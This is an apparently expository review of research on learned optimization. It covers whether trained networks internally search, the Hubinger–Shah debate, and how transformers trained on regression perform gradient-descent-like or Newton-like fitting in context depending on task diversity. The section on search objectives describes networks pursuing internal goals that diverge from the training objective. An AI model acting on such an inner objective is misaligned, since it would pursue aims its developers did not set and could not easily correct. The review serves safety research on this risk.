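A network with a very large collection of heuristics might handle varied instances as well as one that searches. Hubinger and colleagues thought chess was a poor candidate for this, but Shah expected that a large enough network, trained enough, could play well without anything like tree search. Hubinger answered that AlphaZero with its tree search switched off played at about International Master level, which is very strong but not superhuman. He added that it might still have been doing some search inside the network. *Modeling Risks from Learned Optimization* (2021), which maps the disagreements on this subject, treats AlphaZero as unclear evidence because a larger network might have made up for the missing search. It also notes that if networks learn efficiently enough from limited data, an advanced system could consist of many algorithms, each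 highly tuned to its own domain.

Shah went further and claimed that heuristics alone could reach any level of performance. Another commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* responded with a game based on SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any text into a string of 256 bits with no apparent pattern. The game begins with an empty string. On each turn, a player adds "A" or "B", and the function scrambles the result. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1. Players can't tell who is winning by looking at a position, so the only evident way to play well is to compute the results of possible moves.

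The commenter also proposed a one-player version that starts from a random string, and the difference between the versions illustrates the toy model. From an empty string there are only 1,024 possible games, few enough for a network to memorise. With a random start, memorising a table no longer works, so the player has to work out each case. Shah accepted the example at first and limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, though he did not yet know how to define "realistic". Later Shah was less sure that the one-player game was impossible for a network to learn.

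### Whether training can find a search algorithm

Training may never produce a search algorithm, even if one would be the best solution, because gradient descent improves a network through small changes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that performance has to improve more or less steadily along some path from the initial network to the search algorithm. This may be a problem because a partly formed search algorithm may be no better than none. *Decoupling Search and Learning in Neural Net Training* (2025) describes gradient descent as ending up in a single local minimum, a point from which every small change makes performance worse, and being unable to explore other regions where different solutions may lie.

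To represent this in the toy model, suppose training must use 250,000 bits before any search works, and x² more bits after that. Search is then worthwhile only if N is above 1,000. Below that, the best choice is no search, whereas in the original example even ten instances made a little search worthwhile. This version of the model is the most favourable to task restriction, because making a task narrow enough would eliminate search rather than just reduce it.

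Nobody knows how much initial training a real network needs before it can search, and the amount probably depends on the architecture. Hubinger and colleagues expected a network that can represent a wider range of algorithms to be more likely to learn one that searches. Researchers have since found networks that learned to search while training on a single task, so the amount of training needed can't always be prohibitive.

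### The objective of the search

The model predicts how much a network searches but not what it searches for. It counts each bit of search as an improvement in performance, which requires only that the internal objective agree with the base objective on the training instances. In the red-door example, an agent that searches for doors and one that searches for red things could have the same x and the same f(x), so the model gives no reason to expect one over the other.

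Adding more maze layouts with red doors increases N, and so the expected amount of search, but it doesn't separate these two objectives the way adding blue doors would. Reducing variation to discourage search may therefore also remove the instances that would have penalised the wrong objective.

The model also does not distinguish between kinds of search. *Thoughts on Dangerous Learned Optimization* tentatively separates optimizing for a goal by acting on the environment from running a search as one step in a task, and considers only the first dangerous. Both would count towards x.

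Shah doubted that there would always be a single objective to identify. People have broad abilities but no fixed goal. For example, someone who wants a family may later devote their life to public service instead. A trained network might similarly carry its abilities into new situations without a single clear objective, which Shah thought could make it either more or less dangerous. Predicting which objectives emerge would require a different kind of model that covers which strategies training reinforces, such as seeking reward.

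## What transformers trained only on regression compute

The toy model is at best a reason to expect that a network facing varied instances will work out each case at run time, and it doesn't show which algorithm the network would run. In-context regression is a good setting for studying this, because researchers know the right answer to every instance and can compare a trained transformer with textbook algorithms layer by layer. They largely agree that these transformers fit a new rule to the examples in each input, but disagree about which algorithm the transformers use.

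### One hidden rule per sequence

Garg and colleagues (2022) devised the set-up that most of this research uses. For each training sequence, they draw a new random list of hidden weights, w, which defines one regression problem, and several random inputs, each also a list of numbers. To get the output for an input, they multiply each number in it by the corresponding weight and add up the results. The transformer receives these pairs of inputs and outputs, followed by one more input, and has to predict the missing output.

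Training minimizes the squared error of the predictions, averaged over a huge number of sequences. After training, any information the network extracts about a new w exists only in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing the input.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used the same settings as Garg and colleagues, with 20 numbers per input and up to 40 examples per sequence. Its main network was a 12-layer version of GPT-2. Twenty examples without noise are enough to determine 20 hidden weights exactly. The standard method is ordinary least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest total squared error on the examples. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) reports that Garg and colleagues' transformers made predictions very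 similar to those of least squares. The same training method also worked for more complicated rules, including small neural networks and decision trees.

As with the maze solvers, though, similar answers are weak evidence of a similar method. A more informative approach is to work out what a transformer's components could compute, then look for signs of those computations in trained networks.

### One attention layer as one step of gradient descent

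Akyürek and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer can run gradient descent on the examples in its input, but their construction needs several layers for each step. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) gives a much simpler construction that needs one attention layer per step.

Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the hidden weight is 2, and the test input is 3. Gradient descent starts from a guess w₀. It measures how badly a weight w fits the N examples by

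L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)²,

and changes the guess by

Δw = −(η/N) × Σ (w₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ,

where η is the step size. With w₀ = 0 and η = 0.4, the errors w₀xᵢ − yᵢ are −2 and −4. Multiplying each error by its input and adding gives −2 − 8 = −10, and multiplying that by −0.4/2 gives 2. The new weight is 2, and the prediction for the test input is 6.

An attention layer can compute the same prediction in a different way. It multiplies each token by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the layer scores that token's query against the key of every example, multiplies each example's value by its score, and adds up the results. It then multiplies the total by another matrix, P, and adds the result to the token. Before multiplying the values, standard transformers apply a function called softmax to the scores, which makes them positive and sum to one.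 Von Oswald and colleagues left out softmax, which makes the attention "linear".

In their construction, each token holds an input and its output side by side, as (x, y). For inputs of one number, with a semicolon between the rows of a matrix, they set

W_Q = W_K = (1 0; 0 0), W_V = (0 0; w₀ −1), P = (η/N) × (1 0; 0 1).

The query and key of a token are then both its x. The value is w₀x − y, the starting guess's error on that example. The test token begins as (x, −w₀x), which here is (3, 0).

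| | Example (1, 2) | Example (2, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Key | 1 | 2 |
| Score against the test input, 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Value | −2 | −4 |
| Score × value | −6 | −24 |

The products add up to −30, and multiplying by 0.4/2 gives −6. The test token becomes (3, −6), and changing the sign of −6 gives the prediction, 6.

The two answers would match for other numbers too, because both methods compute the same sum in a different order. Gradient descent combines the examples into a new weight and then applies that weight to the test input, while the attention layer multiplies each example by the test input first and then combines the results. The layer therefore never has to compute the new weight, so the number 2 may not appear in its activations, even though its answer is exactly what a weight of 2 would give.

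### Several layers and the curvature correction

The layer also updates the examples. In the worked case, (1, 2) becomes (1, 0) and (2, 4) becomes (2, 0). In general, when the starting weight is zero, the layer replaces each output with the difference between that output and the new weight's prediction. A second identical layer can then take another gradient step on these differences.

The step size of 0.4 happens to solve this problem in one layer. With a step size of 0.2, each layer would remove half of the remaining error, so the implied weight would be 1 after one layer, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and the predictions would be 3, 4.5 and 5.25.

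When each input contains several numbers, the error shrinks faster in some directions than in others. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 in a steep direction and 1 in a flatter one. One step of size 0.1 removes all the error in the steep direction but only 10% in the flatter one. Larger steps help in the flatter direction but overshoot in the steep one, and if the step size is above 0.2, the error in the steep direction grows with every step.

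When von Oswald and colleagues trained networks with several linear attention layers, the networks did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. The extra performance came from a correction for curvature. Besides updating the outputs, each layer can replace every input x with

(I − γXXᵀ)x,

where X contains all the example inputs, I is the identity matrix and γ is a number that training sets. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. A curvature of λ becomes λ(1 − γλ)², so with γ = 0.05 the curvatures of 10 and 1 become 2.5 and about 0.9. A step size of 0.4 then removes all the error in the steep direction and 36% of it in the flat one.

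Von Oswald and colleagues call the combined method GD++. It is still gradient descent, applied to inputs that the network repeatedly transforms. They note that these transformations resemble the first terms of a series for inverting XXᵀ. Inverting that matrix is most of the computation in solving a least-squares problem exactly, so the resemblance matters in the dispute over Newton's method.

The same mechanism can fit curves. Transformers also contain small networks called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, which process each token separately. If an MLP first turns x into suitable features, the attention layer can fit a linear rule to those features. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of random height and phase, giving ten points from each wave as examples. The trained transformer behaved almost the same as an MLP whose last layer they adjusted by one explicit gradient step.

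### Proofs about training

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but gradient training might never find them. The most complete proofs that gradient training does find them are for a single layer of linear attention.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, worked out which weights give such a layer the lowest average error on random regression problems. The answer is one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses a different step size in each direction. For inputs of one number, drawn from a bell curve around zero with variance v, the best step size comes to

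1 / (v(1 + 2/N)).

If v is 2.5 and there are many examples, the best step size is about 0.4, as in the worked case. With only two examples it is 0.2, because a bigger step would overshoot if the two random inputs happened to be unusually large. With a step size of 0.2, the layer would predict 3 for the test input instead of the correct 6. The best possible layer therefore takes smaller steps when it has few examples, and gets easy problems wrong as a result.

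Ahn and colleagues' theorem describes the best weights but doesn't show that training reaches them. Zhang and colleagues proved that training does reach them under an idealised form of gradient descent, with infinitely small steps and an unlimited supply of regression problems. If the layer starts from small weights of a particular form, training always ends at the same kind of solution, even though the loss is not shaped like a simple bowl.

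Their formula also shows where the trained layer fails. In the one-number case, a layer trained on sequences of 20 examples makes predictions about 9% too small, however many examples it gets later, because training has fixed its step size for 20. Changing the spread of the inputs does much more harm. If the examples are (2, 4) and (4, 8), the hidden weight is still 2, but a step of 0.4 leads to a weight of 8 and a prediction of 24 for the test input. Changing the rule itself does much less harm, because given enough examples, the layer comes close to the best linear fit even if the outputs are noisy or follow a curve.

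In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, large transformers with softmax performed better when the inputs changed, especially after training on inputs with varied spreads. This suggests that they compute something other than what the theorem describes, which may make the theorem hard to extend to them.

Less is certain about deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues identified the best two-layer network only after restricting the form of its weights. For more layers, they found weight settings at which the slope of the loss is zero and the network runs gradient descent with curvature correction. These settings may or may not be the best solutions. In experiments with three layers, training produced weights with the predicted structure and a loss close to zero.

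*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) studies softmax attention on classification, where each output is +1 or −1 depending on which side of a hidden boundary the input lies. The loss for an example is e^(−m), where the margin m is positive if the current weights classify the example correctly and negative if they don't. The gradient therefore weights each example by e^(−m), and softmax divides these values by their sum to get each example's share of the attention. If two examples have margins of 1 and −1, the misclassified one gets 88%. A softmax layer can thus take a gradient step divided by the size of the loss, a method called normalized gradient descent, without the approximations that regression requires.

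Zhang and Cao also proved that training finds this layer, and that running it repeatedly gives good answers on new data. But they first trained the layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent, and looped it only afterward. This is weaker evidence about what networks learn without being shown a method than training on the right answers alone would be. Still, the layer learned the normalized method even though it was trained to imitate the ordinary one.

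### Measured agreement in trained networks

Von Oswald and colleagues tested their construction on problems with ten examples of ten numbers each. They trained a layer on newly generated problems at every step, then compared it with the constructed layer on 10,000 further problems. The two layers gave nearly identical predictions and responded in nearly the same way to changes in the test input.

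The researchers also averaged the trained weights with the constructed weights, after correcting for scale, and the averaged layer had the same loss as either original. Averaging two networks that solve a problem differently usually gives a bad network, so this result is much stronger evidence of a shared method than similar predictions are. Like one gradient step, the trained layer failed when the inputs were larger than in training. With a smaller step size, both the trained layer and gradient descent kept reducing the loss when applied 50 times in a row.

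For deeper networks the evidence is more mixed. When the network repeats one layer, adding γ to gradient descent makes it closely match the trained network again, and averaging their weights still works. With five separate layers, GD++ needs a separate step size and γ for each layer, ten parameters in all, to match the network's behaviour almost perfectly, and simple averaging of the weights no longer works. Von Oswald and colleagues plausibly attribute this failure to the many equivalent ways of scaling the layers, but the match in weights remains unconfirmed.

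Agreement also gets worse as the network becomes more like a normal transformer. A single softmax layer with one attention head (one set of query, key and value matrices) can't match a gradient step. A layer with two heads matches it much better, because one head cancels most of the distortion that softmax introduces in the other. This cancellation is visible in the trained weights. Adding layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each token, also reduced performance and agreement.

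### From regression to next-token prediction

All these networks were trained directly on examples laid out as a regression problem. A language model's training data never has such a clear layout, so the model might not develop anything similar. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) came closer to language-model training by training transformers to predict the next item in a sequence.

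In the simplest version, each item is a list of numbers, and a hidden matrix, different for each sequence, turns each item into the next. Each item and the one after it are the input and output of a regression example, but the network has to pair them up itself. The trained networks did this in their first attention layer. After that layer, a linear read-out could recover the previous item from the current token almost perfectly. It could recover little from further back unless the researchers hid part of each item, which made older items useful for prediction.

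The later layers then seemed to fit the hidden matrix. In a six-layer network with linear attention, a formula with 16 numbers per attention head could replace the original 3,200 with almost no loss of accuracy. In standard transformers with softmax and MLPs, a linear read-out predicted the next item more accurately from later layers than from earlier ones, which is consistent with the layers improving an estimate. As sequences got longer, the errors of a three-layer and a seven-layer transformer fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of a curvature-corrected gradient method. The researchers had tuned that method to predict as well as possible, not to match the transformers, so the agreement is more convincing than if they had fitted it to the transformers' errors.

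These experiments also count against a simpler explanation, that the transformers rely on induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier item similar to the current one and predicts whatever came after it. This works poorly when the items contain many numbers, because close matches become rare, but the trained transformers did not have this weakness. An induction head also needs softmax attention to pick out a match, yet von Oswald and colleagues could replace softmax with linear attention from the second attention layer on and lose little accuracy if the items were large enough. The first layer needed softmax to pair up neighbouring items.

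When given ordinary regression problems, with inputs and outputs as alternating items, the same networks improved with more examples, despite never having trained on such problems. But because they had learned to pair every item with the next, they also paired each output with the following, unrelated input. Their error therefore rose briefly before it fell, as also happens in some language models. Explicit least squares shows the same early rise if it uses the same wrong pairs.

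Von Oswald and colleagues built a "mesa-layer" that solves least squares exactly (with a small penalty on large weights) at every point in the sequence, so that a transformer need not approximate the solution over many layers. A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer outperformed seven-layer transformers. MesaNet, a 2025 architecture, also has an optimizer of this kind built in. This matters for concerns about learned optimizers because such systems contain a small optimizer however narrow their training data are.

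Designers can also use optimization as a guide without building in a useful objective. *Looped Transformers as Optimizers* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes each pass through a transformer's repeated layers as a gradient step, and uses this view to design a better-performing loop. But an ordinary loop also fits this framework, with an objective that only measures agreement between the network's current state and the output of its own layers, and steps that discard the old state entirely. Almost any repeated computation can be described as optimization in this way, so the description alone is not evidence of a learned optimizer. The regression results are stronger evidence because the objective is the error on the examples, which researchers can measure separately.

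### Newton's method as a rival

Fu and colleagues argue that deeper transformers use a second-order method rather than gradient descent, meaning one that uses how the slope of the loss changes as well as the slope itself. Their main candidate is the iterative Newton method, which approximates the matrix inverse used to solve least squares more closely at each step.

In the worked case, the least-squares weight is Σxy divided by Σx², or 10/5. Newton's method avoids division by starting with a guess M for 1/5 and repeatedly replacing it with 2M − 5M². Each guess gives a weight of 10M. The following table compares Newton's method, starting from M = 0.1, with gradient descent at a step size of 0.2.

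| Further steps | Weight by gradient descent | Weight by Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 4 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Each step of gradient descent halves the error, while each step of Newton's method squares the error as a fraction of the right answer, which roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

Fu and colleagues trained a separate read-out on each layer of their 12-layer transformer to see which pattern it follows. For each layer, they found the number of Newton iterations and the number of gradient steps whose errors were most similar to the layer's. Between the third and ninth layers, each layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

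The difference was greatest when the inputs varied 100 times as much in some directions as in others. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps to converge, while the transformer still matched about 21 Newton iterations, the same as for evenly spread inputs. The steep directions changed from one sequence to the next, so no single correction learned in training could have worked for all of them. The network must have computed the curvature from the examples in each sequence.

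This is convincing evidence against plain gradient descent, but it doesn't show that the network uses Newton's method specifically. Fu and colleagues found that another second-order method, BFGS, also kept pace with the layers, and they claim only that transformers approximate some method of this type. Their proof that a transformer can run Newton's method uses one layer for each iteration and eight more to set up the calculation and read out the answer, so 12 layers would allow only four iterations. The trained network matched about 21, so it must either use a more compact method than the one in the proof or reach similar errors in a different way.

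The two accounts also overlap. GD++ adjusts for curvature using the current examples, and the 2023 work on next-token prediction found signs that later layers were approximating an inverse. Fu and colleagues mention a later finding by Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method and reach second-order speed. They read this as support for their view, but it could reasonably be read as support for the gradient-descent account too. The disagreement is now largely about what to call a method that uses both gradients and curvature.

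The algorithm a network learns also depends on its architecture, even when the task and data are the same. Fu and colleagues gave the same training to an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a limited memory. Its predictions did not improve from layer to layer, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones. This looks more like gradient descent that updates once on each example.

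### Closed formulas and Bayesian estimates

A network might also compute the answer directly instead of improving it step by step. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) constructs a two-layer transformer that does this when each input is a single number. The first layer computes the average input and average output and subtracts them from the inputs and outputs. The second layer computes how much the inputs vary and how much the inputs and outputs vary together, then uses layer normalization to divide the latter by the former. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), this gives a slope of 2 and again a prediction of 6.

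Hagiwara reports an experiment in which a trained network used this solution. Training penalised large weights and used the least-squares answer itself as the target, both of which favoured a simple formula. The network also only had to divide by a single number, which is far easier than inverting a 20-by-20 matrix. The result shows that a network can fit a rule to its context without anything resembling repeated steps, but it doesn't refute the evidence from larger problems.

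Hagiwara also says it is unclear whether training produces the gradient-descent constructions in the literature. This is a fair description of full transformers, but it seems too sceptical for a single linear layer, given the convergence proof and the comparison of weights.

Other researchers describe in-context learning as Bayesian estimation, a view that Zhang and colleagues trace through several papers. On this view, the network learns in training how likely different rules are, then updates those probabilities using the examples. If the hidden weights come from a bell curve centered on zero and the outputs contain random noise, the best Bayesian estimate is least squares with a penalty on large weights. If the weights and the noise both have a variance of one, the estimate for the two examples above would be 10/6, or about 1.67, instead of 2.

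The Bayesian account is compatible with gradient descent and Newton's method. It specifies which answer the network should give, and either algorithm could calculate that answer. But if training contains only a short list of rules, an ideal Bayesian network would pick from the list, whereas a general-purpose regression algorithm would fit whatever rule the examples suggest. Which of these a trained network does depends on how many distinct rules its training included.

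### Doubts about language models

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues hypothesised that language models learn from context by similar mechanisms, although they expected their findings to explain only part of a complex process. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that the regression experiments provide little support for that hypothesis. A network trained only on regression examples can be expected to develop a regression algorithm, but language models train on ordinary text, which rarely looks like a list of examples followed by a test.

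They also compared the construction with the weights of LLaMa-7B, a language model released in 2023. At that model's size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices would be zero, but LLaMa-7B's matrices have far fewer values near zero. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction, as von Oswald and colleagues had already pointed out. Two matrices full of non-zero entries can have a product that is mostly zeros.

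A more serious objection concerns the order of the examples, which can't affect a gradient step because the step averages over all of them. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMa-7B eight examples of a news-classification task in ten different orders, and its output probabilities changed much more than they did under gradient descent. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent on the whole set. But in language models each token can draw only on earlier tokens, so early examples are processed without the later ones. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues had noted that stacking gradient-step layers under this restriction gives an unusual, biased algorithm. So we would expect some sensitivity to order even if the layers were taking gradient steps.

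Finally, Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its input, with fine-tuning, where it is trained further on the same examples. The two changed LLaMa-7B's outputs in different ways, and the differences varied with the dataset and the number of examples. This counts against the claim that in-context learning amounts to hidden fine-tuning of the language model or its obvious parts. It doesn't rule out gradient steps on some small internal model, which would be much harder to find. Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis", which still seems right for models trained on text.

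### Secure claims about the algorithm

The best-supported claim about a specific algorithm is also the most limited. It is that a single linear attention layer trained on random regression problems learns to take one gradient step, adjusted to the typical spread of its inputs. Researchers have constructed weights that implement this step, proved that training reaches them under idealised conditions, and found that trained weights match them closely. But it is debatable whether one step from a fixed starting point counts as optimization in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because that requires a search through candidates, and the layer evaluates one fixed formula without comparing alternatives.

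Deeper networks are better candidates for learned optimizers, because their layers successively improve an estimate by a standard that researchers can write down. It is also fairly well established that they use information about curvature and that plain gradient descent is too slow to explain their results, but their exact algorithm is still uncertain. No one has shown that these networks represent the squared error explicitly, as the strict definition of a learned optimizer requires. A layer can carry the individual errors forward and reduce them without computing their total.

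For task restriction, how easily the algorithm appeared probably matters more than which algorithm it was. Training on a single task with varied instances was enough to produce something similar to gradient descent or Newton's method, even though no one designed the training to teach either.

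## More data per regression problem versus more distinct problems

Developers can give a network more regression data by generating more sequences from hidden weights already in the training set or by adding new hidden weights. In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, new weights are new instances and favour solving each case at run time, while extra training on a fixed set of instances favours answers built into the network. Garg and colleagues' set-up can't test this because every sequence has its own weights, so the number of sequences and the number of distinct weights always rise together.

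Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) separated the two in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Before training, they drew a fixed list of M weight vectors, and every training sequence used one vector from the list. M is therefore the number of distinct regression problems, which they call tasks, and they could change it without changing the total amount of data.

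### Design of the experiment

Each weight vector contained eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a variance of one. Each sequence used one of the M vectors, picked at random, and 16 new random inputs, with noise of variance 0.25 added to the outputs. The transformer had to predict each output from the input-output pairs before it. Because the inputs and noise were new each time, the transformer could memorise the M vectors but not whole sequences.

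The main network had eight layers and trained for 500,000 steps on 256 sequences per step, or 128 million sequences. That is two million sequences per problem with 64 problems, but only about 3,900 with 32,768. After training, the researchers tested the network on new sequences from the listed problems and on problems outside the list.

### Two ideal estimators

A network that has memorised the list can work out which of its vectors could have produced the examples. Let Eᵢ be the total squared error of vector wᵢ on the examples so far. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the stored vectors,

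w = p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + p_M w_M, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²),

where σ² is the noise variance. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. "List estimator" is a plainer name for it.

If the hidden weights could be anything from the bell curve, the best estimate is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights:

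w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the example inputs, and y contains their outputs. When each input is a single number, this is Σxy / (Σx² + σ²). The formula doesn't involve the list.

Suppose the list contains only the weights +1 and −1, and the examples are four points with x = 1 and y = 0.5. The weight +1 misses each point by 0.5, for a total squared error of 1, while −1 misses by 1.5, for a total of 9. The exponents are −2 and −18, so +1 counts about nine million times as much as −1 and the estimate is almost exactly 1. Ridge gives 2/4.25, or about 0.47. A weight of 0.5 would fit the points perfectly, but it isn't on the list, so the list estimator gives nearly the closest entry instead.

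| Examples, all with x = 1 | List estimator | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| One with y = 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Four with y = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| One with y = 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Four with y = 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

When the hidden weight is on the list, as in the last two rows, the list estimator finds it from one example, while ridge's estimate is still noticeably wrong after four. Memorising therefore helps during training, because for any finite M the list estimator has the lowest possible average error on the training problems. Its advantage over ridge shrinks as M grows, because a longer list covers the space of possible weights more densely and the two estimators converge.

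### The diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training problems, the network behaved like the list estimator, doing as well as possible on those problems and badly on new ones. As M increased further, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. It then did much better than the list estimator on new problems, but made larger errors than necessary on the training problems.

Raventós and colleagues then held M fixed and increased the data per problem by using 512 and then 1,024 sequences per step. For shorter lists, this strengthened memorising, and the network moved closer to the list estimator or further from ridge. Above a threshold somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ problems (16,384 and 32,768), the effect reversed, although one would expect more data per problem to strengthen memorising at any M. The network instead moved closer to ridge on both listed and new problems. Doubling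 the number of training steps instead of the sequences per step gave the same threshold.

The toy model fits the results only below the threshold. It assumes that training finds the best-scoring division of effort, but above the threshold the networks moved away from a solution that scored better.

From 2¹³ training problems on, the transformer also beat a blurred version of the list estimator, which replaces each listed weight vector with a small cloud of possible weights. The cloud size was the one that worked best on new problems. This comparison tests whether the networks were memorising imprecisely, since a blurred list looks a bit like a bell curve. A second test used weights partway between two listed vectors. At the midpoint, a network trained on 32 problems did no better than the list estimator, while one trained on 32,768 did as well as ridge.

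Networks trained on more problems than the threshold might also have needed more time to memorise them. Raventós and colleagues checked this with a smaller, four-layer network, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² problems. Training it four times as long did not move the threshold. Below the threshold, the network typically moved closer to ridge early in training, then away from it towards the list estimator. The time at which it was closest to ridge grew roughly as the square root of M, so four times as many problems about doubled it. Above 2¹⁰ problems this pattern no longer held, and the network kept moving closer to ridge even when the trend implied that it would turn back before the end of the run. This makes undertraining a less likely explanation, though no finite run can rule it out.

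### Model size, weight decay and dimension

The threshold depends on the network as well as the data. Adding layers or width to the four-layer network raised it, while adding width to the eight-layer network made no difference. Extra capacity presumably makes a long list easier to store, at least up to a point. Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero during training, made general solutions easier to get by lowering the threshold, but it also made the predictions less accurate.

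With a larger, 12-layer network, the threshold was roughly 2¹⁴ problems for weight vectors of eight numbers, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. It doubled each time the number of weights doubled, whereas the number of vectors needed to cover the space of possible weights grows exponentially with the number of weights. At 2²⁰ problems, the transformer stayed close to ridge at every vector length, while the list estimator got further from ridge as the vectors got longer. The network therefore can't have generalized just because its training problems covered the space of possible weights. The later paper *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) also finds, in a theoretical model, that longer vectors require more distinct problems.

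### The same inputs and outputs at every M

Only one of the three measures of narrowness, the variety of required solutions, changes with the number of distinct problems, M. It rises from 6 bits with 64 problems to 15 bits with 32,768, and the network shifts from selecting known rules to fitting new ones. This is strong evidence that the variety of solutions matters separately from the input domain and the output format.

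The threshold is also low compared with the full variety of the task. Eight weights at eight bits each allow 2⁶⁴ possible rules, and 2¹⁵ problems cover about one in 560 trillion of them. A task can therefore lead to a general solution with far less than the maximum variety.

If a developer divides about a million regression problems (2²⁰) equally among 1,024 services, each service has 1,024 problems. That is well below the threshold for the eight-layer network, so with enough data per problem, each service's network should come to rely on its list of problems, as advocates of splitting hope. But if every request involves new weights, each service still faces an unlimited supply of problems, even when it handles only its own region of the weight space.

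Even below the threshold, the networks use their context to select a rule. The list estimator scores M candidates by how well they fit the examples, which is arguably closer to search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense than the ridge formula is. The network can ignore the examples only when M = 1. Restricting variety in this experiment limited which rules the network could select, but it still chose among them at run time.

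Raventós and colleagues describe in-context learning as "potentially harmful", citing Hubinger and colleagues, because nobody builds the learning algorithm into the network. They also say it is unclear how to divide language models' training text into tasks. Without such a division, nobody can say whether a translation system is above or below a threshold of this kind.

### General solutions that fade

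The network may behave differently at the end of training than it did halfway through. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied the shift away from ridge in a two-layer transformer, with weight vectors of the same length and half the noise variance. With 16 to 128 training problems, the error on new problems first fell towards that of ridge, then rose as the network specialised in the training problems. With 362 or more, the network stayed close to ridge until the end of training.

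A network trained on 64 problems can therefore learn a fairly general form of regression and then lose it. Testing only the final network would not reveal this, and stopping training early on the same task would produce a different kind of network.

Carroll and colleagues' threshold is also far below the 16,384 or more that Raventós and colleagues found. Part of the difference comes from the method, since Carroll and colleagues looked at where training ended up, while Raventós and colleagues looked at the effect of extra data. The difference also fits the finding that smaller networks have lower thresholds. The 1,024 problems per service in the example above would be too few for the eight-layer network to become general but more than enough for this two-layer one. So making services small and cheap could encourage general fitting at run time, at least in regression.

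### Accuracy against complexity

It is easy to see why a network would end up memorising, since that gives the lowest training error. What needs explaining is why it would learn the less accurate general solution first. Carroll and colleagues borrow an answer from Bayesian statistics, in which the best explanation of a small amount of data is often a simple one, and a more complex explanation wins only once there is enough data to justify it. After n samples, the log of the odds in favour of the ridge solution is roughly

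Δλ × log n − Δℓ × n.

Here Δℓ is the extra loss per sample from using ridge, and Δλ is the extra complexity of the list solution, roughly a count of effective parameters. If Δλ is 100 and Δℓ is 0.001, ridge is favored until about 1.4 million samples. If adding problems to the list cuts Δℓ to 0.0001, ridge is favored until about 17 million, even if Δλ stays at 100.

Their measurements mostly agree with this account. As M grew, the difference in loss shrank and the complexity of the memorising networks rose, passing that of ridge at about the point where fading began. However, the complexity unexpectedly levelled off above 32 problems, possibly because the networks stored their lists incompletely. Gradient descent is also not Bayesian inference, so the formula is at best an analogy for training.

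Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, turned a similar idea into numerical predictions. Besides regression, they studied a classification task and a task in which the network predicts the next ball drawn from one of many urns. They modelled each network's output as a blend of the memorising and general estimators. The memorising estimator has more than half the blend when

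γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL > C,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is the extra loss of the general estimator, and C is the extra complexity of the memorising one. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each estimator needs. The constants γ and α, and an exponent inside C, came from fitting the formula to some of the trained networks.

The left side grows during training while C stays the same, so the general solution leads early and the memorising one overtakes it later. Adding problems raises C, because the list gets longer, and lowers ΔL, because the estimators become more alike. If 1 − α were one half, doubling C and halving ΔL would make the memorising solution overtake after 16 times as much training. In the urn experiments, the delay did grow faster than the number of urns. For regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions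 on average, with only three fitted constants.

Wurgaft and colleagues also found that wider networks memorise more, and that the fitted penalty on complexity falls as width increases. A network's capacity therefore affects how narrow a given list of problems is in practice, since one network may easily store sixteen thousand rules when another cannot.

### Whether the general solution lasts

On both Bayesian accounts, a model should eventually memorise at any finite M, as long as memorising gives lower loss. Raventós and colleagues' results suggest that this never happens above the threshold. Carroll and colleagues do not resolve the conflict, but they list limited capacity and insufficient training among the possible reasons for it.

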